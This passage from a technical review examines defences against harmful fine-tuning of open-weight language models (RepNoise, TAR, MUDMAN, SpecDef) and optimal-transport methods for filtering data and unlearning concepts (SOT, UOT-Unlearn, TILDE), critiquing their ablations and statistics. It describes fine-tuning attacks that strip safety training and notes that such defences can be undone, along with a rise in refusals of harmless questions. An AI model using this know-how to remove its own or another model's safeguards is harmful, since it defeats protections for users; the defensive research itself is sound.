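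A mask excludes the tokens that the harmful and safe texts share, mainly those in the question. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations on the question are the same whichever answer follows. Without the mask, the noise term would scramble these activations, but the preservation term relies on them to keep the model able to understand the question and decline to answer.

### Estimating the distance to noise

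The theory behind RepNoise uses KL divergence, which requires the probability density of the harmful activations. Training supplies only samples. One could fit a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to them, and its divergence from the noise in $d$ dimensions would be

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma + \|\mu\|^2 - d - \log\det\Sigma\right)$$

But if a batch supplies 2,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, there are fewer samples than dimensions, so the determinant of $\Sigma$ is zero and the divergence is infinite and can't guide training. MMD can be computed from the distances between samples alone. Two noise vectors of this size are typically about 90 apart, so the kernel must be wide enough to be sensitive to distances of that size. Combining several kernels of different widths helps with this.

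The switch to MMD also changes what the loss measures. The KL version compares noise with the distribution of activations for each text separately. If each of these distributions matched the noise, an activation would contain no information about which text it came from. MMD compares noise with the activations of all the texts together, and matching those is a much weaker requirement.

For example, suppose four harmful texts have activations at 5, 6, 7 and 8 on a line. With a kernel width of 1, their squared MMD from Gaussian noise is about 1.09. If training moves them to −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15, the squared MMD falls to 0.003. The four points now look like a typical sample of noise, but each text still has its own position, so a later layer could tell them apart. If training instead moves all four to 0, no information about the text remains, but the squared MMD is 0.16, so the noise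 term penalizes this arrangement more than the one that preserves the information.

A real network may still lose information, since it is difficult to rearrange thousands of activations into a Gaussian cloud while keeping every text recognisable. But the loss function does not guarantee the loss of information that the theory requires.

### Noise, a single vector or safe embeddings

The same reasoning distinguishes noise from the other targets. The table assumes that training reaches each target perfectly.

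| Target | Information removed | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| One random vector, as in RMU | All differences between harmful activations | The same unfamiliar vector every time |
| Gaussian noise, as in RepNoise | Patterns in the set as a whole, but not necessarily the identity of each text | A different unfamiliar vector for each text |
| A set of safe embeddings | Whatever separates harmful from safe inputs | Familiar vectors that lead to ordinary output |

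Moving all harmful activations to a single vector would remove the most information, if they reached it. The advantage of matching them to noise is that training can draw a new sample at each step. Changing RMU's vector at each step cancels its effect, but RepNoise can use new samples because its MMD loss depends on the spread of the noise as well as its average.

Safe embeddings suit an image generator because it has to produce an image for every prompt. A language model can refuse instead, and RepNoise trains it to do so. The noise matters only if something makes the model start a harmful answer anyway. The later layers then receive vectors they cannot use, much as in RMU, and the ascent term also makes the harmful words unlikely.

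### Resistance in the 2024 tests

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 kinds of harm. They varied the number of examples and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A classifier then scored the model's answers to new questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The table gives averages of these scores, not attack success rates.

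| Defence | Before | 3×10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples | 3×10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 6×10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 6×10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 8×10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 8×10⁻⁵, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Ascent and preservation | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
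| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

RepNoise was the only method that kept the score low throughout. Security Vectors had the advantage of assuming that the defender controls the fine-tuning, but it still became less effective as the learning rate rose. More refusal training did not help.

In the main test, RepNoise had trained on the same examples that the attack used, which favoured the defence but seems to have made little difference. When Rosati and colleagues withheld whole categories of harm from the defence, or gave the defence and the attack different halves of the data, RepNoise scored at most 0.14, against 0.35 to 0.81 for the undefended model. But the protection did not extend reliably to harmful data from other sources, so a defender would need to anticipate what data an attacker will use.

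RepNoise also kept scores at or below 0.12 on Llama 2 13B and four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some of these models scored low because they stopped writing coherent text during the attack. When asked about stealing corn, for example, one Qwen model replied with a garbled sentence about people eating it. The attacker still does not get a useful model, but a score near zero does not necessarily mean that the model refused.

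### Which parts do the work

The next table removes one component at a time, under three of the same attacks.

| Version of RepNoise | 3×10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples | 8×10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 8×10⁻⁵, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| No noise term | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| No ascent term | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Ascent only at the last layer | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| No mask | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
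| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that both loss terms for harmful data are necessary, but the evidence is much stronger for the ascent term than for the noise term. Without ascent, the model became more harmful than the undefended one even under the weakest attack. Applying ascent at every layer also matters, since the version restricted to the last layer did poorly in all three tests.

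The noise term seems to help only against the stronger attacks, where results varied most between training runs. With two other random seeds, the full method did no better against the strongest attack than the version without noise. (The paper's text describes one of these seeds as especially resistant, which contradicts its table.) A single run without the noise term therefore cannot show that removing the noise caused the higher score. The evidence for the mask has the same weakness. At a learning rate of 6×10⁻⁵, the version without the mask scored 0.67 after 1,000 harmful examples and 0.00 after 10,000, although more harmful examples would be expected to raise the score.

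Rosati and colleagues chose their settings by searching a grid of 630 combinations and comparing results on the strongest attack. If outcomes vary this much by chance, such a search will partly select lucky runs. The paper also lists loss weights of 1 and 0.001 but assigns them inconsistently. Its formula gives the smaller weight to the ascent term, while its algorithm gives it to the noise term. If the algorithm is right, the noise term had little influence on training.

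They then froze some of the model's 32 layers while training the defence.

| Layers frozen | 3×10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples | 3×10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 6×10⁻⁵, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Freezing the first layers removed all protection, while freezing a similar number of final layers made almost no difference. This supports the claim that a durable defence has to reach the early layers. The score of 0.67 from freezing only the last layer probably also reflects chance variation, because freezing that layer along with the 11 before it gave 0.13.

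### Did RepNoise remove information?

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* classifies RepNoise as a defence that eliminates harmful representations. To test whether it does, Rosati and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell harmful answers from harmless ones using the average activations at each layer.

The classifiers were on average only 0.3 percentage points less accurate for the model in the main results than for the undefended model, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier version, trained with a weight of 4 instead of 0.001, reduced the accuracy significantly. But it was much less resistant to fine-tuning, with a score of 0.65 under the strongest attack, compared with 0.12 for the model in the main results. If RepNoise worked by removing this information, the earlier version should have been more resistant.

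The classifiers measure only whether a model can recognise a harmful answer, which it may need to do to refuse. A model could lose the details of how to commit a crime and still recognise a description of one. A better test would check whether the activations still contain those details.

Plots of the last layer's activations show the harmful examples much closer together after RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues interpret as a loss of structure. The plots do not establish that the activations came to resemble Gaussian noise, because activations that collapsed towards a single point would produce similar plots.

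RepNoise also failed to give lasting protection to a version of Llama 2 without safety training. This suggests that the method works partly by reinforcing refusals the model has already learned.

### The effect on ordinary use

RepNoise barely affected scores on standard benchmarks. On Llama 2 7B, the MMLU score fell from 46% to 45%, and the largest loss on the other benchmarks was two points, on a set of school science questions. The defended model could also still learn harmless tasks. After fine-tuning on five datasets for turning descriptions of games, restaurants or weather into structured data, its scores were within 0.01 of the undefended model's.

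Performance dropped more on harmless questions that sound dangerous. On XSTest, the share of these that the model answered fully fell from 88.1% to 71.4%, mostly because it gave more partial refusals, which mix an answer with an objection. Users would notice a drop of almost 17 points, though Rosati and colleagues call the increase in refusals small.

RepNoise made no clear difference against attacks through prompts. The success rate of GCG, an automated attack, fell from 11% to 5% on 64 harmful requests, or from about seven successes to three. RepNoise would therefore have to supplement other defences.

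### Later tests and successors

Qi and colleagues tested the released RepNoise model with the original code and settings. They reproduced the published scores, but the protection did not hold reliably when they repeated the tests. They compare evaluating a defence to rating a safe, which might be certified to withstand common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Claims about defences for open weights need to be similarly precise about what the defences withstand.

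They drew the same conclusion about TAR, which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced. TAR first pulls harmful activations towards random vectors, much as RMU does. It then uses meta-learning, training a copy of the model on harmful data as an attacker would and adjusting the original so that such training achieves less. In its developers' tests, TAR withstood many of the 26 fine-tuning set-ups for biology, though its robustness varied with the type of fine-tuning.

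*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that keeps the meta-learning but protects benign behaviour differently. RepNoise lets the harmful terms disturb the model and relies on the preservation term to repair the damage. MUDMAN blocks disruptive changes in advance by changing a weight only if the unlearning gradient and the gradient on benign text have the same sign. For example, if the unlearning gradient for three weights is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and the benign gradient is (0.1, 0.4, 0.3), the update becomes (0.5, 0, 0.2).

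In their ablations on three small models, this masking accounted for most of the 40% improvement they reported over TAR. They removed TAR's initial step of moving activations towards random vectors to make the comparison cleaner. The result therefore supports selective updates but does not show whether that step would make either method more durable.

In February 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, some of whom had worked on RepNoise, published *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They re-tested ten earlier defences, including RepNoise, and found that none withstood standard fine-tuning across a range of learning rates. Even before fine-tuning, RepNoise suppressed hazardous biology knowledge less than most of the other defences did. Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.2% on the biology part of WMDP without a defence, 32.5% with RepNoise, 25.9% with RMU and 25.1% with circuit breakers.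 The 2024 tests of resistance measured something different, because they scored written answers to harmful questions rather than this kind of knowledge.

The 2026 paper also suggests why gradient ascent gives so little lasting protection. The weights of a large pretrained model are already close to those that would perform a new task well, harmful tasks included, so a defence has little room to increase the distance that an attacker's training must cover. The theory behind RepNoise had left out the curvature of the loss, which determines how large a training step can safely be. For a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}Lw^2$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight $w$ to

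$$(1-\eta L)\,w$$

With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ and a curvature of $L = 10$, one step reaches the minimum. With $L = 1{,}000$, the same learning rate overshoots the minimum and lands 99 times as far away on the other side. The attacker would need a much smaller learning rate, but updates below a certain size have no effect.

SpecDef, the method proposed in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, raises the curvature without trying to remove any information. It greatly enlarges part of a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. This takes seconds, and in tests on an 8-billion-parameter model it changed the MMLU score by at most 0.6 points. With a large enough increase, fine-tuning on hazardous biology made the model break down at every learning rate tested. However, the paper also proves that an attacker who knows enough can undo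 any defence of this type with computation proportional to the model's size. The higher curvature also obstructs harmless fine-tuning.

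## Matching whole distributions while avoiding harmful regions: optimal transport methods

RepNoise and the Carnegie Mellon project both match distributions with MMD. Optimal transport is an alternative to MMD that also determines where each vector should go. Two methods from 2026, SOT and UOT-Unlearn, use it to match a wanted distribution while avoiding unwanted content. A third method, TILDE, has the same aim but does not use transport.

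SOT selects and weights the examples used to fine-tune a language model, while UOT-Unlearn and TILDE retrain image generators based on the images they produce. None of the three trains a model to move its embeddings or activations away from a harmful concept, but their experiments are relevant because they test avoidance both alone and combined with matching. Avoidance alone badly damaged unrelated images in TILDE and did not make the model safer in SOT, where it is also unclear how much avoidance adds to matching.

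### The cheapest way to move one distribution onto another

Suppose one distribution puts weights $a_i$ on its points, another puts weights $b_j$ on its own, and moving one unit of weight from point $i$ to point $j$ costs $C_{ij}$. A transport plan $T$ specifies how much weight goes from each point to each other point. The transport distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$\mathrm{OT}(P,Q) = \min_T \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,C_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = a_i, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = b_j$$

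In the earlier MMD example, the unsafe points were 3 and 4 and the safe points were 0 and 1. If each point has weight ½ and the cost is the squared distance, moving 3 to 0 and 4 to 1 costs ½ × 9 + ½ × 9 = 9. Moving 3 to 1 and 4 to 0 costs ½ × 4 + ½ × 16 = 10. The first plan has the lower cost, so it is the optimal plan and the transport distance is 9.

The two measures also behave differently for distant points. With a kernel width of 1, the squared MMD between these sets is 1.53. Moving the unsafe points to 103 and 104 raises it only to 1.61, but raises the transport distance to 10,609. The transport distance can therefore guide training even when the sets are far apart. But a push to increase this distance has no limit, like the push in RepBend, unless the cost function has a maximum.

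### SOT: choosing training data with two reference sets

Fine-tuning can weaken a language model's safety training even when only a small part of the data is harmful. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) introduced Safety Optimal Transport (SOT), which cleans the data before fine-tuning. Unlike RepNoise, SOT requires the defender to control the fine-tuning, because an attacker with the model's weights could skip the cleaning.

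SOT runs each question and answer through the original model and takes the last layer's activation at the last token. The cost of moving weight between two examples is the cosine distance between their activations. If $P(w)$ is the training set with a weight $w_i$ on each example, $Q$ a safe reference set and $M$ a harmful one, SOT chooses the weights that minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OT}(P(w),Q) - \lambda\,\mathrm{OT}(P(w),M)$$

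The first part pulls the training set towards the safe examples, and the second pushes it away from the harmful ones. Only the examples' weights change, while the activations stay fixed. SOT then discards the 20% of examples with the lowest weights and fine-tunes the model on the rest, giving more influence to examples with higher weights.

Two references can separate examples that either one alone would confuse. Suppose a training set contains four examples with these average distances:

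| Training example | Distance to safe set | Distance to harmful set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe question | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Unusual safe question | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Harmful request worded like the task | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unusual harmful request | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The pull alone ranks the disguised harmful request above the unusual safe question, and the push alone ranks the unusual harmful request above the ordinary safe question. The difference between the two ranks both safe questions first. Kadadekar similarly found that safe examples are a better guide when combined with unsafe ones.

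If SOT fully optimised the pull alone, without the smoothing it uses to compute transport plans quickly, the formula implies that each safe reference example would take all its weight from the nearest training example. The experiments use 50 safe references, so at most 50 of the 5,000 training examples would keep any weight. If SOT fully optimised the push alone, again without smoothing, all the weight would go to the single training example farthest from the harmful set, whether or not that example is safe. In practice, SOT stops after 250 rounds, when the weights still vary only moderately.

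### What the push and the pull contribute

The ablation study fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a general instruction dataset in which 10% of the examples were harmful. A second language model judged the replies to 1,000 harmful requests, and harmfulness is the share of replies it judged harmful. Helpfulness is a grade from 1 to 5 on ordinary tasks.

| Version | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
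| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.426 | 3.764 |
| Pull only | 0.224 | 3.780 |
| Push only | 0.441 | 3.779 |
| Both, weighting without selection | 0.377 | 3.745 |
| Both, selection without weighting | 0.205 | 3.834 |
| Both, general safe examples as reference | 0.543 | 3.816 |
| Full SOT | 0.197 | 3.895 |

SOT's developers attribute the push's poor result to its lack of a "constructive target". They expect a model trained this way to avoid harm but become less helpful. In their measurements, however, the model was as helpful as with the pull alone and did not become safer.

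A better explanation is that the push alone selected the wrong examples. In a separate test, the share of harmful examples it found grew only in proportion to the number of examples discarded, as with random selection. It also gave a low weight to a reply that refused to reveal a singer's home address, presumably because refusals resemble the harmful conversations they respond to. Discarding refusals could make a model less safe.

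It is unclear whether adding the push to the pull makes the final model safer. The drop from 0.224 to 0.197 is only 1.5 times the standard error from the choice of test prompts, and training adds further variation. Discarding 20% of the examples at random, which should barely change the proportion of harmful data, changed harmfulness by between −0.07 and +0.08 across four datasets.

The filtering test gives better evidence that the push helps. With both terms, SOT found nearly all the harmful examples while discarding few others. With the pull alone, it also found most of them, but only after discarding about 20% of the data. Since SOT discards 20% anyway, both versions remove most of the harmful examples, which may explain why the final models differ so little.

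Selection accounts for most of the benefit, and weighting adds little. The average weight was 0.77 for harmful examples and 1.01 for safe ones. SOT takes the exponential of the weights before fine-tuning, so a typical harmful example that was not discarded would still have about 79% of the influence of a safe one.

The choice of safe reference set matters much more than the choice of harmful one. SOT normally uses safe examples from the customer's own task. Replacing them with general safe examples from BeaverTails made the model more harmful than ordinary fine-tuning did. The safe answers in BeaverTails often respond to dangerous questions, so a pull towards them may favour harmful conversations on similar subjects. Changing the harmful reference set made almost no difference, with a harmfulness of 0.194.

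Averaged over four tasks, SOT lowered harmfulness from 0.37 to 0.09 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.65 to 0.21 on Qwen3 8B. DSIR, an older method that only compares the frequencies of words and short phrases with those in a safe set, lowered it to 0.12 and 0.25, so much of the safety benefit doesn't require transport or activations. DSIR also takes five seconds, compared with 11 minutes for SOT. SOT had a clearer advantage in preserving task performance. On Llama, for example, accuracy at classifying news articles was 85.9% with SOT and 75.7% with DSIR.

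### Unbalanced transport: accepting some mismatch

Ordinary optimal transport has to match the target distribution exactly. If 10% of the target images are ships, 10% of the output must be ships, however high their transport cost. Unbalanced transport replaces this requirement with a penalty for mismatch, so a plan can leave out most of the ships if that reduces the transport cost by more than the added penalty.

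Choi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, apply this to image generators that turn noise into a picture in a single step. Such generators have no intermediate steps for the usual unlearning methods to change. Their method, UOT-Unlearn, looks for a plan $\pi$ that minimises

$$\int c(x,y)\,d\pi(x,y) + D(\pi_0\,|\,\mu) + D(\pi_1\,|\,\nu)$$

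Here $c(x,y)$ is the cost of changing image $x$ into image $y$. The two $D$ terms measure how far the plan's starting distribution $\pi_0$ and final distribution $\pi_1$ deviate from the intended ones, $\mu$ and $\nu$. Choi and colleagues use the original generator's images for both $\mu$ and $\nu$, so they don't need the original training data. But the target $\nu$ then contains the unwanted class, so removing that class increases the mismatch penalty.

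The cost depends on whether the new image lies in the region to avoid. Let $d$ be the cosine distance between the image's features and the average features of the unwanted class:

$$c = \begin{cases}\lambda\,(m-d) & \text{if } d < m\\ \tau\,\|x-y\|^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first line is a push with margin $m$. The second keeps other images close to what the original generator produced from the same noise. It also applies to a ship image that has just left the region, so it favours replacements that resemble the original picture. This fits Choi and colleagues' examples, in which ships turn into other objects with a similar layout.

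### The trade-off in numbers

A simplified version shows how the cost and the penalty interact. Suppose that ships make up 10% of the original images, each ship costs $C$, changing an image is free, and KL divergence measures the mismatch. The best share of ships, $q$, then satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{-C}$$

A cost of 1 reduces the share of ships from 10% to 3.9%, and a cost of 3 reduces it to 0.55%. No finite cost removes them entirely, although Choi and colleagues write that the optimal plan puts no probability in the unwanted region.

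The theory does not seem to fully explain their results at the settings they used. The best values in their ablation were $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 0.34$, so the penalty for a ship is at most 0.34. In the simplified version, this would reduce the share of ships only to 7.3%, removing about 27% of them, and penalizing changes to images would make the removal smaller. The measured removal was about 85%. Training may stop far from the optimum, or the code may scale the terms differently from the formula.

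### Results of UOT-Unlearn

Choi and colleagues removed cars, frogs and ships, one class at a time, from CTM and MeanFlow, two models that generate small photographs. The table gives averages over the three classes. FID covers only the classes the model should keep.

| Method | Removed, CTM | FID, CTM | Removed, MeanFlow | FID, MeanFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 4.64 | – | 8.01 |
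| Gradient ascent | 74.2% | 147.00 | 79.9% | 70.69 |
| Selective Amnesia | 72.5% | 51.61 | 80.5% | 41.51 |
| SalUn | 60.8% | 42.02 | 75.8% | 32.72 |
| UOT-Unlearn | 85.5% | 6.96 | 92.4% | 19.53 |

UOT-Unlearn has the best averages, but it removed the most in only three of the six individual tests. Its advantage in image quality is more consistent, though part of it comes from how Choi and colleagues adapted the existing methods, which were made for other kinds of generator. For Selective Amnesia and SalUn, they trained the model to output random noise in place of the unwanted class. Noise images worsen FID, whereas UOT-Unlearn replaces the class with recognisable pictures.

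On a larger generator, UOT-Unlearn removed 85.1% of goldfish and raised the FID for 36 other aquatic classes from 11.57 to 20.16. Gradient ascent raised it to 79.89.

In an ablation, Choi and colleagues varied the cost weight and the margin when removing ships from CTM. A weight of 0.1 was too weak, while a weight of 5 worsened both removal and image quality. A margin of 0.30 or less left traces of ships, and one of 0.40 or more began to damage other classes. They did not test ordinary transport or remove the mismatch penalties, so their experiments do not isolate the benefit of unbalanced transport.

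The method is also untested on harmful content. Removing 85% of ships leaves about one in seven, which would be too many if the images were sexual. Images of ships probably cluster around their average, but images of violence vary much more, so a single average may represent them poorly.

### TILDE: the smallest change that removes a concept

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, consider the ideal result to be a model trained from scratch without the unwanted images. Training one would be too expensive, so TILDE does not use its distribution as the target. It instead looks for the distribution closest to the original model's, measured by KL divergence, that contains little enough of the concept. For an image $x$ and a prompt $y$, the solution is

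$$p^*(x\,|\,y) = \frac{p_{\text{pre}}(x\,|\,y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(y)}$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the original distribution, $E(x)$ measures how strongly the image shows the concept, $\beta$ sets the strength of the change and $Z(y)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same exponential form as the ship example, but TILDE does not charge for the distance between an old image and its replacement.

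In practice, TILDE measures the concept with $s$, the CLIP similarity between the image and a short description such as "Pikachu". The energy, which now includes $\beta$, is zero up to a threshold $\tau$ and then rises steeply:

$$E(x) = \lambda\left(e^{\alpha\,\max(0,\,s-\tau)} - 1\right)$$

For example, with $\tau = 0.22$, $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 2$, an image with a similarity of 0.20 keeps its full weight, one at 0.25 keeps about half, and one at 0.32 keeps 3%. Suppose a prompt originally produces Pikachu 50% of the time, a cartoon dog 30% and a cartoon cat 20%, and the Pikachu images have a similarity of 0.32. After reweighting, the shares are about 3%, 58% and 39%, so the dog is still one and a half times as likely as the cat.

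This target works less well when the user prompts directly for Pikachu. If 99% of the original images show Pikachu, it still appears in 76% with the same settings. Reducing that to 5% requires an energy of about 7.5 instead of 3.4. The resulting images then come mostly from the 1% of originals without Pikachu, which may include images where the model failed to follow the prompt.

### Reaching the target one denoising step at a time

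The energy depends on the finished picture, but the model has to choose each denoising step before the picture exists. TILDE therefore learns about a quantity $F_t(z_t)$, which reflects how likely the unfinished image $z_t$ is to become an acceptable picture. It adjusts each step so that

$$\frac{P_\theta(z_{t-1}\,|\,z_t)}{P_{\text{pre}}(z_{t-1}\,|\,z_t)} = \frac{F_{t-1}(z_{t-1})}{F_t(z_t)}$$

Multiplying these ratios over all the steps cancels every intermediate $F$, leaving only $F_0/F_T$. Setting $F_0$ to $e^{-E}$ and keeping $F_T$ constant gives the target distribution. In practice, training only matches the gradients of the two sides, and George and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee that the full equation holds. Training takes three to five hours per concept on one GPU.

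### Results and ablations of TILDE

In the main tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a second model judged whether each image showed the concept. "Related kept" is how often Stable Diffusion still drew similar concepts, such as another cartoon character. Concept Ablation trains the model to replace the unwanted concept with a chosen alternative.

| Method | Objects removed | Related kept | Characters removed | Related kept | Styles removed | Related kept |
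|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 62% | 87% | 92% | 57% | 29% | 93% |
| Concept Ablation | 61% | 91% | 97% | 59% | 86% | 72% |
| DUO | 91% | 76% | 97% | 46% | 56% | 49% |
| TILDE | 97% | 72% | 99% | 64% | 88% | 76% |

TILDE is the only one of these methods that did well in all three groups, though its lead within each group is often small. Concept Ablation nearly matched it on characters and styles, and DUO kept slightly more related objects but removed slightly fewer targets. George and colleagues list nudity among their concepts, but these averages exclude it, and the tests do not use adversarial prompts.

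For each of three painters' styles, they also approximated the ideal model by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on a collection of styles without that one. They compared this model with each unlearned model using FADE, a measure based on KL divergence in both directions. TILDE had the lowest average distance, 130, but this is weak evidence because UCE scored 138 despite removing few styles, and Scissorhands, another unlearning method, scored 150 despite an FID of 171, which indicates badly damaged images.

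The ablations, which removed Pikachu, are more informative.

| Version | Pikachu removed | Related kept | Unrelated kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TILDE | 99% | 76% | 88% |
| No threshold | 100% | 8% | 49% |
| Lower the energy without matching the target | 98% | 61% | 33% |
| Related prompts added to training | 99% | 84% | 88% |

Without the threshold, even a slight resemblance to Pikachu counted against an image, and the model lost almost all the related characters. Raising the threshold above 0.22 made the model forget Pikachu much less reliably.

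The third version gives the clearest evidence for combining avoidance with matching. It uses the same energy as TILDE but only minimizes it. The model could do this by producing the same few harmless pictures for every prompt, so nothing preserves the variety of the original model. This version removed Pikachu almost as reliably, but the share of unrelated concepts that the model could still draw fell from 88% to 33%. In SOT, the push alone left helpfulness intact, probably because every example it could choose was still ordinary training data. An image generator's output isn't restricted in this way, so it has a greater need for a distribution to match.
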